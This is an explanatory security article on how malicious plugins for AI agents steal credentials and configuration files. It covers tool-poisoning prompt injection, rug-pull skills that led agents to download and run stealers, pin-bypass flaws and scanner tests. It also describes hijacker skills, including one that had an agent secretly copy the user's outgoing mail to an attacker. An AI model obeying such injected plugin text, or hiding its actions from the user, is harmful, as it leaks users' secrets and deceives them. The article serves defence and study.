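# How Malicious Plugins Steal Configuration Files from AI Agents, and How to Stop Them

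## Agents, plugins and the configuration files they can reach

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can call tools, read files and act on a user's behalf. Users add abilities to their agents by installing plugins, often written by strangers. Many agents run on the same laptops and build servers where people keep passwords, access keys and login tokens, often in plain text files. A malicious plugin's code can open such a file and send it to an attacker, or the plugin's text can get the agent to read the file and hand over the contents. How easy each method is depends on how agents call tools, where plugin code runs and what is stored on the disk.

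### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. The client, the product that runs the model and connects it to plugins, does the rest of the agent's work. Most clients now connect to plugins through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside tools. An MCP server is the program that offers the tools. When the project released the current version of the standard in July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits.

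In a hypothetical example, a developer uses a coding agent on a laptop and installs a small plugin that converts units. The plugin offers one tool, which accepts a number and two unit names. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client first requests the plugin's list of tools. For each tool, the plugin returns a name, a plain-language description and a schema that formally defines the arguments it accepts. The client copies these definitions into the model's context, the accumulated text the model receives as input.

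Now the developer asks how far 26.2 miles is in kilometres. The model finds a tool in its context whose description fits, and outputs a request that names the tool and gives the arguments 26.2, miles and kilometres. The client passes this request to the plugin, whose code does the arithmetic and returns 42.16. The client then adds that result to the context. The model reads the longer context and either answers the developer or requests another tool call. A big programming task can repeat this loop hundreds of times.

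Two features of the loop help an attacker. First, the model chooses a tool by its description and never sees the code behind it, so nothing in the loop checks that the two match. Second, the description is in the context even if the user never needs the tool, because clients load the tool definitions of every connected server when a session starts. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) point this out in *@SKILLS*, though their concern is wasted space, since they promote a rival way of delivering skills. A plugin's author can therefore put text in front of the model before the plugin has done any work, and again each time a tool returns a result.

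The standard recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. However, it uses the word "should", which in a technical specification leaves a client free to do otherwise.

### Where a plugin's code runs

"Plugin" covers three rather different arrangements. For the purposes of theft, what separates them is whose computer runs the code and with whose privileges.

A remote MCP server runs on a machine its author owns or rents, and the client reaches it by web address. The server's code has no privileges on the user's laptop, so it cannot open files there. It receives only what the client sends, namely the arguments of each call and any token the user has set up for signing in. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's ChatGPT Plugins, which ran from 2023 to 2024, all worked this way.

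A local MCP server is a program that the user downloads and the client starts on the user's machine. In its documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic recommends local servers for tools that need direct access to the system. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises clients to warn users that these servers run with the same privileges as the client. On an ordinary desktop, the client can read any file the user can read, so a unit converter installed as a local server can too, even though it needs none of those files.

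A skill is a folder that must contain one file of written instructions and often holds scripts as well. The skill's name and one-line description go into the model's context at the start of every session. If the model selects the skill as relevant to a request, it loads the full instructions, and if those call for a script, the agent runs it. Li and colleagues stress that only the script's output enters the context, never its source code.

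How much a skill's script can reach depends on the product. According to Li and colleagues, the same skill runs inside a sandbox (an environment where the operating system limits what a program can touch) on Anthropic's hosted service, but with the user's full privileges in Claude Code on a laptop, unless the user switches on the isolation that Claude Code now offers. Any claim about what skills can read therefore applies only to a particular client and its settings. Controls on MCP don't necessarily cover skills either. Meller (2026) points out in *From magic to malware*, written for the password-manager company 1Password, that a skill need not use MCP at all. Its scripts run outside the tool calls that an MCP check would inspect.

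### The files worth stealing

To connect an agent to a service, a client stores in the agent's settings which server to start and which credential to give it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code keeps its MCP entries in two files, one of them in the user's home folder. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can keep its login tokens in a file named auth.json, which OpenAI's *Authentication* page says to treat "like a password".

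Agents can also reach files that have nothing to do with them. Developers commonly keep a project's database passwords and service keys in an environment file inside the project folder. SSH keys, which log their holder into servers and code hosts, and cloud account credentials are kept in standard folders, so attackers know where to look. Li and colleagues list cloud tokens, package-manager credentials and environment files among the targets of a campaign of malicious skills in July 2026.

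Agent memory is the newest kind of configuration file. Many agents keep standing instructions and notes about the user in text files that they load at the start of each session. These files describe what the user works on and with whom, and what the agent may do without asking. They can also contain passwords, although they shouldn't.

In February 2026 the security firm Hudson Rock found that malware had copied the whole configuration folder of someone who used OpenClaw, a popular personal agent. The settings file held a token that would let a thief connect to the victim's agent from elsewhere, if the machine accepted outside connections. A second file held the private key the device uses to prove its identity. The thief also got the memory files, which Hudson Rock expects to contain daily logs and private messages. The malware was probably a variant of Vidar, an off-the-shelf information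 stealer active since 2018, the firm's Alon Gal told The Hacker News (2026). No plugin was involved, and the malware had no component written for OpenClaw. It copied files by extension and folder name, and the agent's files happened to match. A plugin author who knows exactly where a client keeps its settings can find them more easily.

### Why the secrets are in plain text

Users leave these secrets readable partly because the safer method is not always available. With OAuth, the "sign in through your browser" system, a server can obtain a short-lived token with limited permissions, but many services do not support it. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP*, an April 2025 study by the security firm Trail of Bits, explains how keys then end up in the client's settings file. If a service offers only a long-term key, the user must give that key to the MCP server. Most servers expect it as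 a startup argument or an environment variable, and the client takes those values from its settings file, which holds the server's startup instructions.

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) found that popular quickstart guides show users how to paste a key into the MCP settings, and that examples for the Postgres database include a full connection string with the username and password. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, so it has a stake in the subject, but readers can check its claims against the guides.

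Trail of Bits found that keys can also leak through chat logs. Some users type a key into the chat for the model to pass along, and the client saves the conversation to a log. In the firm's tests, every account on the machine could read the logs of the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf, as well as the settings file of Anthropic's Claude Desktop on a Mac. Tightening those permissions would help on a shared computer, but it would do very little against a local plugin, which runs as the file's owner.

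Clients can instead keep credentials in the operating system's encrypted store. Codex can do this, but in its automatic mode it falls back to a plain file if the machine has no such store. The Trail of Bits findings are more than a year and a half old, and products may have changed since. But the practice has not died out. SecretSpec's *Claude Code Stores OAuth Tokens in Plaintext* makes the same complaint about a more recent client, though it also promotes SecretSpec's own software as the remedy.

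GitGuardian searched public code on GitHub and found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files during 2025, of which 2,117 still worked when the company tested them. Those figures cover only files that people published by mistake. Data from an attack called Shai-Hulud 2, in which malicious software packages collected secrets from the computers that installed them, gives a better view of private machines. GitGuardian re-scanned the data stolen from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of them still valid. More than half of the machines were automated build servers, so the results may not be typical of developers' laptops. Each valid secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as settings files, shell profiles, build outputs and caches, so locking down the agent's settings file still leaves about seven other copies.

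A settings file is especially worth stealing because it holds credentials for unrelated services in one place. An agent that works with a code host, a database and a design tool needs a credential for each, and the client lists them together. Anyone who has a credential can use it, within the limits the service set for it. One stolen file can therefore give an attacker access to every service whose credential it contains, and that access may last. When GitGuardian retested secrets that had leaked and worked in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

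### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

A thief who gets code onto the machine doesn't need the model. The other way in is prompt injection, which is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model follows that line even though the CV was supposed to be data.

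David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece in December 2025 to talk security people out of a comforting comparison with SQL injection, in which an attacker typed commands into a web form and the database ran them. Engineers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input separately so that the input cannot run as a command. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes a similar problem in the telephone network. Phone switches once took their control signals over the same line as the callers' voices, so a person who whistled the right tones could operate them. Moving the control signals to a separate channel fixed this.

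A language model receives the user's request, the client's standing instructions, the plugin's descriptions and the contents of any file the agent has opened as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), and it predicts what comes next. Clients add tags that label each part of the sequence by source, such as the user or a tool, and developers train models to give tool text less authority. But the tags are also tokens, so whether the model uses them as intended depends on its training.

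In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well that training holds. They built classifiers that read a model's internal activity and report which role the model assigns to each piece of text. They trained the classifiers on passages that were identical except for their tags, so that the classifiers would learn only about the tags. Then they took a conversation about gardening with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b and tagged all of it as user text. The model still went by how the text sounded. The classifiers rated the passages that sounded like the model's own reasoning at 85% for reasoning, the same as under the correct tags, and at 2% for user text.

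Attacks also succeeded more often when this confusion was greater. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate was 2% where the measured confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

In the same study, however, plainly worded injections failed at least 98% of the time against every model but one. Ye and colleagues suspect that models have mostly learned to recognise familiar attacks rather than to identify who is giving a command, which would leave them more vulnerable to unfamiliar attacks. They tested OpenAI models from 2025, and newer ones may well resist more. David C, whose argument does not depend on the model's generation, doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection in the way engineers fixed SQL injection. He advises designers to treat the model as "inherently confusable" and limit the damage it can do.

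Plugins make the problem worse in one respect, because a model has to act on a tool's description to use the tool, whereas it can treat a web page as mere information and still do its job. Prompt injection in a tool description is called tool poisoning. Skills contain hardly any data to separate from instructions, since a skill file consists of instructions that the client gives the model to follow.

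### The attacker and the two routes

The attacker is someone who publishes a plugin. Li and colleagues describe what such an attacker can and cannot do with skills, and nearly all of it also applies to MCP servers. The attacker can publish under any name, change the plugin after people have installed it, and control whatever the plugin downloads while it runs. Some attackers take over an honest author's account and gain that author's users. But the attacker has no access to the victim's machine beyond what the plugin obtains, and cannot alter the model or force anyone to install anything.

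For the theft to succeed, someone must install the plugin, the plugin's code or the agent must be able to read a file that holds secrets, and the file's contents must be able to reach a place where the attacker can collect them. The theft fails if any one of these conditions is missing, so a defence can be worth having even if it does nothing about the other two.

In the unit converter example, the settings file of the developer's coding agent holds two tokens, one for the company's code host and one for its customer database. The converter needs only a number and two unit names, so it has no legitimate use for either token. It could do its job without opening a file or contacting the internet.

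Suppose the converter is malicious and runs as a local server. Its first route to the settings file is its own code, which opens the file and sends the contents to the attacker when the client starts the plugin. When a user later asks it to convert miles, it still returns the correct answer, 42.16. The theft does not involve the model and leaves no trace in the context, so even a model with perfect judgement could not prevent it. A skill with a script can do the same thing as soon as the agent runs the script.

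The second route is to trick the agent into sending the file. The plugin's code can be harmless, but its text falsely says that a conversion requires the contents of the settings file. The agent reads the file with the file-reading tool it needs for other work, then passes the contents to the converter as an argument. Because the contents leave in an ordinary tool call, a remote server can steal a file from a disk it can't access, and a review of the plugin's code won't reveal the theft. The MCP specification partly addresses this by recommending that clients show users the inputs of a call before sending it, to prevent "malicious or accidental data exfiltration". This relies on a developer who asked only for a unit conversion to notice the file's contents in the call.

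## How malicious plugins get installed

The developer who wants a unit converter will probably look for one in a registry, a public site that lists plugins and shows how to install them. In early 2026, the main registries for skills did almost no checking, and attackers were publishing there in bulk. Some of their skills were malicious from the first day, while others became malicious only after thousands of installs.

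### What registries checked in early 2026

The community registries skills.rest and skillsmp.com crawl the code-hosting site GitHub and list the skill folders they find, so authors don't have to submit their skills. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither site vetted its listings, and that in January 2026 no company behind an agent ran an official registry covering all the skills in use.

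Anyone whose GitHub account was more than a week old could freely upload to ClawHub, the registry for the personal agent OpenClaw, according to VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*.

Lax entry rules do more damage with agent skills than with phone apps, because phones confine each app to a sandbox, while many agents run a skill with all the user's privileges. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, points out that a malicious skill can also act through accounts the agent is already signed in to. The attacker can then use those accounts without stealing a password.

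### What 98,380 skills contained

Liu and colleagues crawled both community sites in January 2026 and collected 98,380 skills. They then narrowed the collection down in three steps.

They first searched the skills for 14 suspicious patterns without running anything. They used text matching on both the scripts and the written instructions, and also had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 read the instructions, because an attacker can phrase the same demand in many ways. This static analysis flagged 4,287 skills, or 4.4%, but could not determine what their developers intended. A script that reads an access key may be stealing it or may need it to do its job.

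The researchers ran all 4,287 skills, each in an isolated container with fake service and SSH keys planted inside and software that recorded network traffic and opened files. They started each skill three to five times with different inputs, under a limit of 60 seconds. The planted keys opened nothing, so a legitimate skill did not need to send them anywhere, and a fake key in the outgoing traffic was good evidence of theft. Other warning signs included connections to undocumented sites and unexpected attempts to gain administrator rights. At least one warning sign appeared in 762 skills.

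Finally, two of the researchers separately reviewed all 762 skills, comparing each skill's behaviour with its documentation. They counted a skill as malicious only if both thought it at least probable. That left 157, about one in 630 of the original collection. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools that look alarming when they run, such as password managers and software for testing a network's defences. The registries later removed all 157, which Liu and colleagues treat as outside confirmation. This is weak confirmation, since a registry has little reason to keep a skill that has been reported as malicious.

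The confirmed skills fell mostly into two types. The 110 "Data Thieves" had code from the internet downloaded and run, usually alongside steps to collect keys. The 16 "Agent Hijackers" used written instructions to override the agent's rules. Eight skills did both and 23 did neither. The two types resemble the two routes to a settings file, through the plugin's code or through the agent, but the hijackers were mostly designed to gain control rather than steal secrets. One email skill had the agent copy outgoing messages to the attacker and not mention it.

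Even the skills that steal data relied heavily on text. Liu and colleagues labelled 632 instances of attack techniques in the 157 skills, of which 84% were in the skills' instruction files and only 8.5% were in scripts. A reviewer who reads only the code would miss most of them. One skill was an almost exact copy of a legitimate one for making presentations, 487 lines long, and the three lines the attacker had added were enough to upload the user's files.

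Liu and colleagues labelled 112 instances of collecting keys from environment variables, the values a program receives when it starts, and only 17 of reading credential files. Restricting access to those files would not have stopped the more common method.

One publisher skews all these figures because it produced 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%). Each posed as an add-on for a different brand, in fields from finance to healthcare. All 85 shared 26 identical lines, including an assurance that the user's credentials were never transmitted. At least 83 of them collected keys and ran remote scripts, so at most 35 skills from other publishers ran remote scripts. Without this publisher, the Data Thieves' share would drop from 70% to less than half. The study is better evidence that one person or group could mass-produce malicious skills unnoticed than of what a typical attacker does.

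### Why 157 is a lower bound

The container tests could catch only skills that did something malicious within a minute. They would have missed a skill that waited for a certain date or a company's live server, or one that detected the test container and did nothing malicious there. The remaining 94,093 skills matched no pattern, and Liu and colleagues ran only 150 of them, as a sample of harmless examples. The two reviewers disagreed about 12 of the 150 and replaced them, so a skill that matched no pattern was not always obviously safe. The study also excluded MCP servers and privately shared skills.

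Liu and colleagues rechecked 413 of the 4,130 flagged skills they had not confirmed as malicious. They judged that 1.9% were attacks the tests had missed, which would mean about 78 among all 4,130. They classed another 93.2% as dormant malware, whose triggers the tests had not set off. If that share held for the whole group, there would be about 3,850 more malicious skills, nearly 25 times the confirmed number. That is hard to believe, because a condition in a program is not malicious in itself, and they say elsewhere in the paper that the number of dormant threats is unknown. The estimate of 78 is more reasonable, though it rests on only about eight skills in the sample.

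When Liu and colleagues repeated the crawl of the registries later in 2026, they found 12.6 times as many skills. Paubox, citing Help Net Security, reports that another group of researchers scanned 60,000 skills by March and nearly 900,000 by May, while the number they called malicious rose from about 600 to more than 3,000. A skill chosen at random was therefore less likely to be malicious in May (about a third of 1%) than in March (about 1%), although Paubox presents the change as a fivefold jump.

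### ClawHavoc

Attackers uploaded the first malicious plugins, at least 14, to OpenClaw's plugin registry, ClawHub, between January 27 and 29, 2026, according to a timeline by Secure Blink. By February 1, there were more than 230 across ClawHub and GitHub. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) describes them as imitations of useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trading systems and social media managers.

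Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security firm Koi, then audited every skill on ClawHub with the help of an OpenClaw agent. Koi found 341 malicious skills, 335 of them from a single campaign it named ClawHavoc. News reports have since given at least three different totals for the outbreak.

| Date in 2026 | Source of the count | Malicious skills | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1 | ThaiCERT | More than 230 | Skills on ClawHub and GitHub |
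| February 2 | Koi | 341 | Audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub |
| February 5 | Antiy, in VPNCentral | 1,184 | Packages linked to 12 publisher accounts |
| February 16 | Koi | 824 | Continued scans as ClawHub passed 10,700 skills |

Koi's two figures differ because the firm kept scanning while the registry almost quadrupled in size. The malicious share fell from 12% to just under 8% over that time. The figure of 1,184, from the Chinese security firm Antiy, is eleven days older than Koi's 824, so later growth can't explain why it is higher. Antiy counted packages by the accounts that published them, and one account had published 677. Such a count can include repeated uploads and packages that ClawHub had already taken down, which is the most likely reason for the gap. Adding the totals would count many of the same skills twice.

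Unit 42 cites a still higher figure from the security firm Bitdefender, which found malicious content in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks. All of these figures are far above the 0.16% that Liu and colleagues confirmed on the other registries, partly because Liu and colleagues counted only skills they had observed behaving maliciously. But ClawHub was also small and new, so one active attacker could upload a noticeable share of its skills.

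OpenClaw's creator responded in early February with a feature that lets users report suspicious skills. Reporting can shorten an attack, but only if someone finds the skill and recognises the problem.

### Tricking the user, or taking the agent's configuration

Most ClawHavoc skills tricked the user into installing malware rather than attacking the agent. The Hacker News reported that their documentation claimed the skill needed another program first, and users who followed the instructions installed Atomic Stealer, which steals passwords from Macs. ThaiCERT compares this to ClickFix, a scam that uses a web page to trick visitors into running the attacker's command. The same malware could have arrived through a fake video player, and the usual protections against malware apply. The stealer can still steal the agent's files, as in the OpenClaw theft that Hudson Rock documented.

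A smaller group of skills targets the agent's own configuration. Some skills in the collection of Liu and colleagues searched specifically for the tokens that give access to Anthropic's models and to GitHub. One sent all the agent's requests to Claude through the attacker's server, exposing every prompt and piece of code in them. Another abused Claude Code's hooks, commands that the client runs automatically at set moments, to send the results of tool calls to an outside server. Liu and colleagues counted only six skills that attacked the agent platform itself in ways like these. Zenity (2026), which sells security for agents, announced in August that it had found dozens of malicious skills in public registries, designed to do things like manipulate agent configurations and send out data.

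This distinction affects which defences help. Limiting what the agent may read can help a great deal against a skill that works through the agent, but it won't protect a user who installs a password stealer by hand, outside the agent. An attacker can also combine the two methods by having the agent install the malware, without having to persuade the user. A campaign in July 2026 did this with skills that were harmless when they first appeared.

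### Rug pulls

The developer approves the unit converter based on the version available that day. The author can publish a different version the next week under the same name, with the same reviews and install count. If the new version is malicious, this is called a rug pull. The author may have planned it all along, sold the project, or lost control of the account.

Plugins make rug pulls easy because many clients download the latest version of a plugin, whatever it contains. In its August guidance on Claude Code plugins, Red Hat (2026) warned that updates were not verified. A user who ran the install command again got whatever was in the author's repository at that moment.

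The best-documented case is the July campaign, which Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs almost day by day. On July 2 the attacker registered a web address that imitated the name of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied Paperclip's entire public repository, including its skills. By July 5 the copied skills were listed on skills.sh, a registry run by the hosting company Vercel, and one already showed 2,264 installs. At that point the skills were still identical to the genuine ones, so a reviewer would have found nothing wrong with them.

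On July 11 the attacker added a malicious setup guide in seven places. The main skill files still described legitimate tasks and sent the agent to the guide only when Paperclip had to be installed or started. The attacker used a normal feature of skills, which split long instructions into several files so that the agent loads only what it needs. Some skills also referred to one another, so a skill with no malicious command could lead the agent to one that had one.

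An agent that followed the guide downloaded a program from the attacker's server and ran it. On a Mac or Linux machine, the program checked 127 locations, mostly for developer secrets such as SSH keys, cloud credentials and the environment files in project folders, and sent what it found to the attacker. Zenity Labs also lists the configuration of AI coding tools among the targets, but none of the 138 file paths it published is specific to an agent. The closest are files in the project folder with general names such as settings.json.

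By August 2 the skills showed more than 1.7 million installs in total. Zenity Labs says it doesn't know how many people were affected. The total can't be used to count victims because it measures installs rather than people, combines several related skills, and includes some installs from before the skills turned malicious. The high install numbers helped the attacker by putting the skills on the registry's trending list, at number 8 on the day they became malicious.

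The same attacker also targeted PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, where researchers found the malicious packages much faster. They spotted the first on July 13, in under two hours, and the second on July 20, within an hour. On skills.sh, the malicious skills stayed up for three weeks, until Zenity Labs found them while testing skills for a conference talk. Vercel and GitHub then removed them within 12 hours. Attackers have targeted PyPI for years, and outside researchers watch new packages there closely. The skill registries evidently had no comparable monitoring in July. Even after their quick discovery, both PyPI packages continued to record downloads until July 26.

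### Pinning a version by its hash

The standard defence against a rug pull is to pin the plugin to one version, identified by its hash. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from one or more files, and changing a single character in those files produces a different hash. Git, which most developers use to track versions of their code, labels every saved version (called a commit) with a hash, usually written as 40 characters. A plugin marketplace can review one commit and record that commit's hash in its catalogue. An agent that installs the plugin should then accept only that commit, whatever the author publishes later.

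Pinning the unit converter would keep the developer on the version somebody checked. In the Paperclip case, pinning the copied skills to their July 5 version would have kept out the setup guide added on July 11.

But pinning to the July 11 version would have given almost no protection. A hash can confirm that files are unchanged, but not that they are safe. It also covers only the files in the repository. The program that stole the secrets came from the attacker's server when the agent followed the guide, so the attacker could replace it at any time without changing the hash. Remote MCP servers have a similar gap, because the code runs on the author's machine and the user has no copy to check.

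Pinning also delays security fixes, because somebody has to review each new version and update the pin before the plugin receives them. If people routinely approve updates without reading them, a malicious update can get installed just as it could without pinning.

### Plugin4Shell

A pin also depends on the agent to enforce it. In September 2026 the security firm AIR disclosed in *Plugin4Shell* that the four leading coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI) had failed to enforce pins.

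Each agent requested the pinned commit from Git but didn't check that it had received it. Git also lets a repository's owner name branches, and under certain conditions a misleading branch name took priority over the commit's hash. The agent then installed the attacker's code and reported that it had installed the pinned version. Gemini CLI had a slightly different flaw with the same result. According to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), the fix is one line of code that checks which commit arrived and stops the installation if it doesn't match the pin.

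To use the flaw, an attacker had to control the plugin's repository. That restricted the attack, but AIR counted 925 skills, used by 134,000 agents, whose repositories someone had been able to take over from their maintainers. Pinning was supposed to protect users after such a takeover. AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because an agent could install the attacker's replacement automatically, even if the user had picked a reviewed plugin from a trusted marketplace.

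AIR told the four vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared the firm's account of the repairs with the vendors' own pages in late September:

- Anthropic fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179, released on June 16, but the release notes don't mention the repair.
- OpenAI fixed Codex in version 0.146.0, and its public list of changes includes the new check.
- AIR reported no fix for GitHub Copilot, and Digital Matters found no sign of one.
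- Google told AIR that it would not repair Gemini CLI, which it is retiring.

A marketplace can't fully protect the unrepaired agents, because the mistake happens on the user's machine. It could accept plugins only from code hosts that forbid the misleading names, but AIR says this would in practice limit it to GitHub and wouldn't help Gemini CLI. AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, and says customers of both were unaffected. AIR's main finding can be confirmed without trusting the firm, because OpenAI's published change adds the check that AIR had found missing.

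### Fake Claude Code plugins in late 2026

Two incidents this autumn used Claude Code's name, and pinning would have helped little in the larger one. On November 26, AIR reported a campaign it calls TrojanPony, which had been running since July. The attacker published supposedly improved versions of popular skills for coding agents, including ponytail, agents-council and andrej-karpathy-skills. The copies worked (Faisal, 2026, *TrojanPony Hid Windows Malware in Fake AI Coding Skills*), so users had no obvious reason to be suspicious.

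Each copy also contained a genuine, digitally signed updater for the text editor Notepad++ and a malicious file that the updater loaded when it ran. This installed a Windows program called MopsStealer. According to IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026), the program can download further components that steal credentials, and it survives a restart. These skills were malicious from the start, so pinning one to a fixed version would have kept the malware in place.

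Of the 487 repositories that headlines attributed to the campaign, 413 were surviving copies of the malicious skills, according to IT之家. The rest were 51 repositories connected with a fake PC version of the video game GTA VI, 20 legitimate developers' repositories that the attacker had broken into, and three fraudulent AI desktop apps. The 413 copies are forks, which GitHub keeps under other accounts, and they remained after the attacker's original account was gone. Five of the malicious repositories had a total of 2,482 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, and the researchers suspect that someone inflated the number.

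The other incident involved an editor extension rather than a skill or an MCP server. The extension, distributed through the marketplace of the code editor Cursor, posed as the official one for Claude Code. Cursor had removed it by October 30, when Socket published *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace* (2026). *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported that the extension gathered information about the user's machine and tried to open a hidden remote connection to it. Cursor said that two malicious versions had gone out to as many as 5,000 users.

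The attackers had published them with a stolen marketplace credential. CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026) traces the wider break-in to an access key held by one of Cursor's suppliers. That key opened an archive of old coding-agent sessions. Some still contained working credentials, which the attackers reportedly used to get further into Cursor's systems. The TrojanPony attacker also used a stolen credential, a GitHub token, to put malware in the 20 legitimate repositories, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026). Secrets stolen from one developer can therefore help an attacker reach others through a publisher they have good reason to trust.

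Registries check more than they did in January. skills.sh now shows independent security audit results beside its listings. But when AIR published its findings in late November, one of the TrojanPony skills was still on the site, with all three of its audits marked as passed.

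## Plugins whose own code steals files, and how well scanners catch them

A plugin's code can steal a settings file without involving the model. Some registries look for such plugins with scanners, programs that examine a plugin's files and classify it as malicious or harmless. The best scanners now catch most malicious plugins in tests, but they also flag many harmless ones. Because malicious plugins are rare, nearly all the alarms on a real registry are false.

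### How the code reaches the files

The unit converter runs as a local server with the developer's own privileges, so it can open the coding agent's settings file. Security researchers call this ambient authority, meaning that a program gets its user's access simply by running, with no separate permission for each secret. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to skills, whose scripts can often reach environment variables, settings files and the network in the same way.

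The connection that sends the file to the attacker looks much like the one a legitimate currency converter makes to fetch exchange rates. Chen and colleagues found a real skill that offered weather forecasts while its script read the user's credential file and sent it to an outside address.

Because the theft bypasses the model, a better-behaved model wouldn't prevent it. A model could help by reading the code before it runs, and many newer scanners use one this way.

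### What the code can take

Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalTool*, list 13 things a malicious tool's code might do, including deleting files and tying up the processor. The ones that matter here are:

- **File theft.** The code reads local files that hold the agent's memory, documents or credentials, and sends them to the attacker.
- **Secret searching.** The code looks through folders for environment files and reads the credentials inside.
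- **Theft of inputs.** The code copies whatever the agent passes to the tool. It either sends the copy out at once or saves it in a local file for later.

Hu and colleagues point out that a tool's code normally receives only the arguments of the call, not the user's conversation. Stealing inputs would therefore get the author of a unit converter only numbers and unit names, whereas an email tool receives every message it sends. A remote server can also steal inputs, and a scanner has no copy of its code to examine.

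### Scanner tests on malicious tools

Hu and colleagues ran six scanners on two sets of malicious tools. The first set has 1,300 standalone tools, 100 for each behaviour, that perform only the malicious act. The second has 5,727 real tools from public directories, each with a malicious function embedded, that still do their advertised jobs. To measure false alarms, they also ran the scanners on 4,846 other real tools that they presumed harmless, taken from 1,147 code repositories.

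The table gives each scanner's false negative rate (the share of malicious tools it passed as safe) for file theft and secret searching. The last column gives its false positive rate (the share of harmless repositories it flagged). This rate is an average of the paper's results for 11 categories of tool, weighted by the number of repositories in each.

| Scanner | File theft missed: standalone | File theft missed: embedded | Secret searching missed: standalone | Secret searching missed: embedded | Harmless repositories flagged |
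|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Bandit | 65% | 13% | 11% | 5% | 63% |
| Semgrep | 100% | 60% | 100% | 61% | 17% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 24% | 49% | 51% | 67% | 38% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 7% | 20% | 97% | 90% | 0.6% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 13% | 36% | 84% | 71% | 36% |
| All six combined | 4% | 8% | 8% | 4% | 66% |

VirusTotal, a Google service, scans a file with many antivirus products. Bandit and Semgrep search for risky patterns in any kind of code. The scanners from Tencent, Cisco and AntGroup use a language model to examine agent tools specifically.

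Cisco's scanner detected file theft well, missing at most a fifth of the file-stealing plugins and flagging only about seven of the 1,147 harmless repositories. That is much better than the paper's conclusion of "limited effectiveness" suggests, because that conclusion covers all 13 behaviours, and most scanners did worse on behaviours such as overloading the processor.

The same scanner missed 97% of the secret-searching samples, probably because they only had to find and read an environment file, which legitimate programs often do at startup. A real thief would also have to send the contents somewhere, which would make the code look more like the file-theft samples. The 97% therefore probably overstates how often Cisco's scanner would miss a complete theft.

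Bandit's detection rate rises sharply when the malicious function sits inside a real tool, but many of those detections may have little to do with the function, because Bandit also flags 63% of harmless repositories. The combined scanner, which raises an alarm if any of the six does, has the same problem. Two of the researchers inspected 200 of the presumed harmless tools it had flagged and found that none showed explicit malicious behaviour.

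Hu and colleagues' second explanation for the improvement is that malicious code can stand out more against normal code. Cisco's scanner missed 99% of the standalone tools that saved their inputs to a local file, but only about 10% of the embedded ones.

The results also depend on what a scanner reads. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested Cisco's MCP scanner in an offline mode that read only each server's list of tools and their descriptions. The scanner caught 15.9% of the malicious sessions and flagged 16.3% of the others, so a flagged session was about as likely to be malicious as an unflagged one. If an attacker changes only a server's code, the list stays the same, so a scan in this mode can't detect the change.

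### Why VirusTotal missed almost everything

VirusTotal caught only 4 of the 2,600 malicious tools that Hu and colleagues submitted, even though they counted a tool as caught if just one antivirus product flagged it. Antivirus products are good at recognising known malware and code that closely resembles it. These tools were new, and a few lines of code that open a file and make a web request look like code in many legitimate programs.

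Real attacks show the same pattern. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) ran VirusTotal on 703 malicious skills from ClawHub. It caught 99.3% of the 609 skills that delivered separate malware, because it could recognise the programs and downloads involved. It caught three of the 33 skills that stole credentials.

VirusTotal therefore scores very well on a collection full of ClawHavoc-style installers. It caught 88% of the 703 real skills, but only about 7% of the other 3,241 malicious skills in the same study. A clean VirusTotal result is some reassurance that a skill doesn't install a known password stealer, but almost none that a converter doesn't contain theft code its author wrote from scratch.

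### Why one scanner can score 93% and 15%

The two sets of malicious skills in this comparison were built in opposite ways. Guo and colleagues wanted to cover every kind of attack, including kinds that criminals rarely use. They had a language model write new skills to add to the 703 real ones, many of which they had recovered from old versions of code repositories. They ran each new skill in an isolated container and kept the 3,214 that showed evidence of the intended attack. Another 27 came from the scanners' own test files. Their harmless skills were the 4,000 most downloaded on ClawHub, which had already passed the site's screening.

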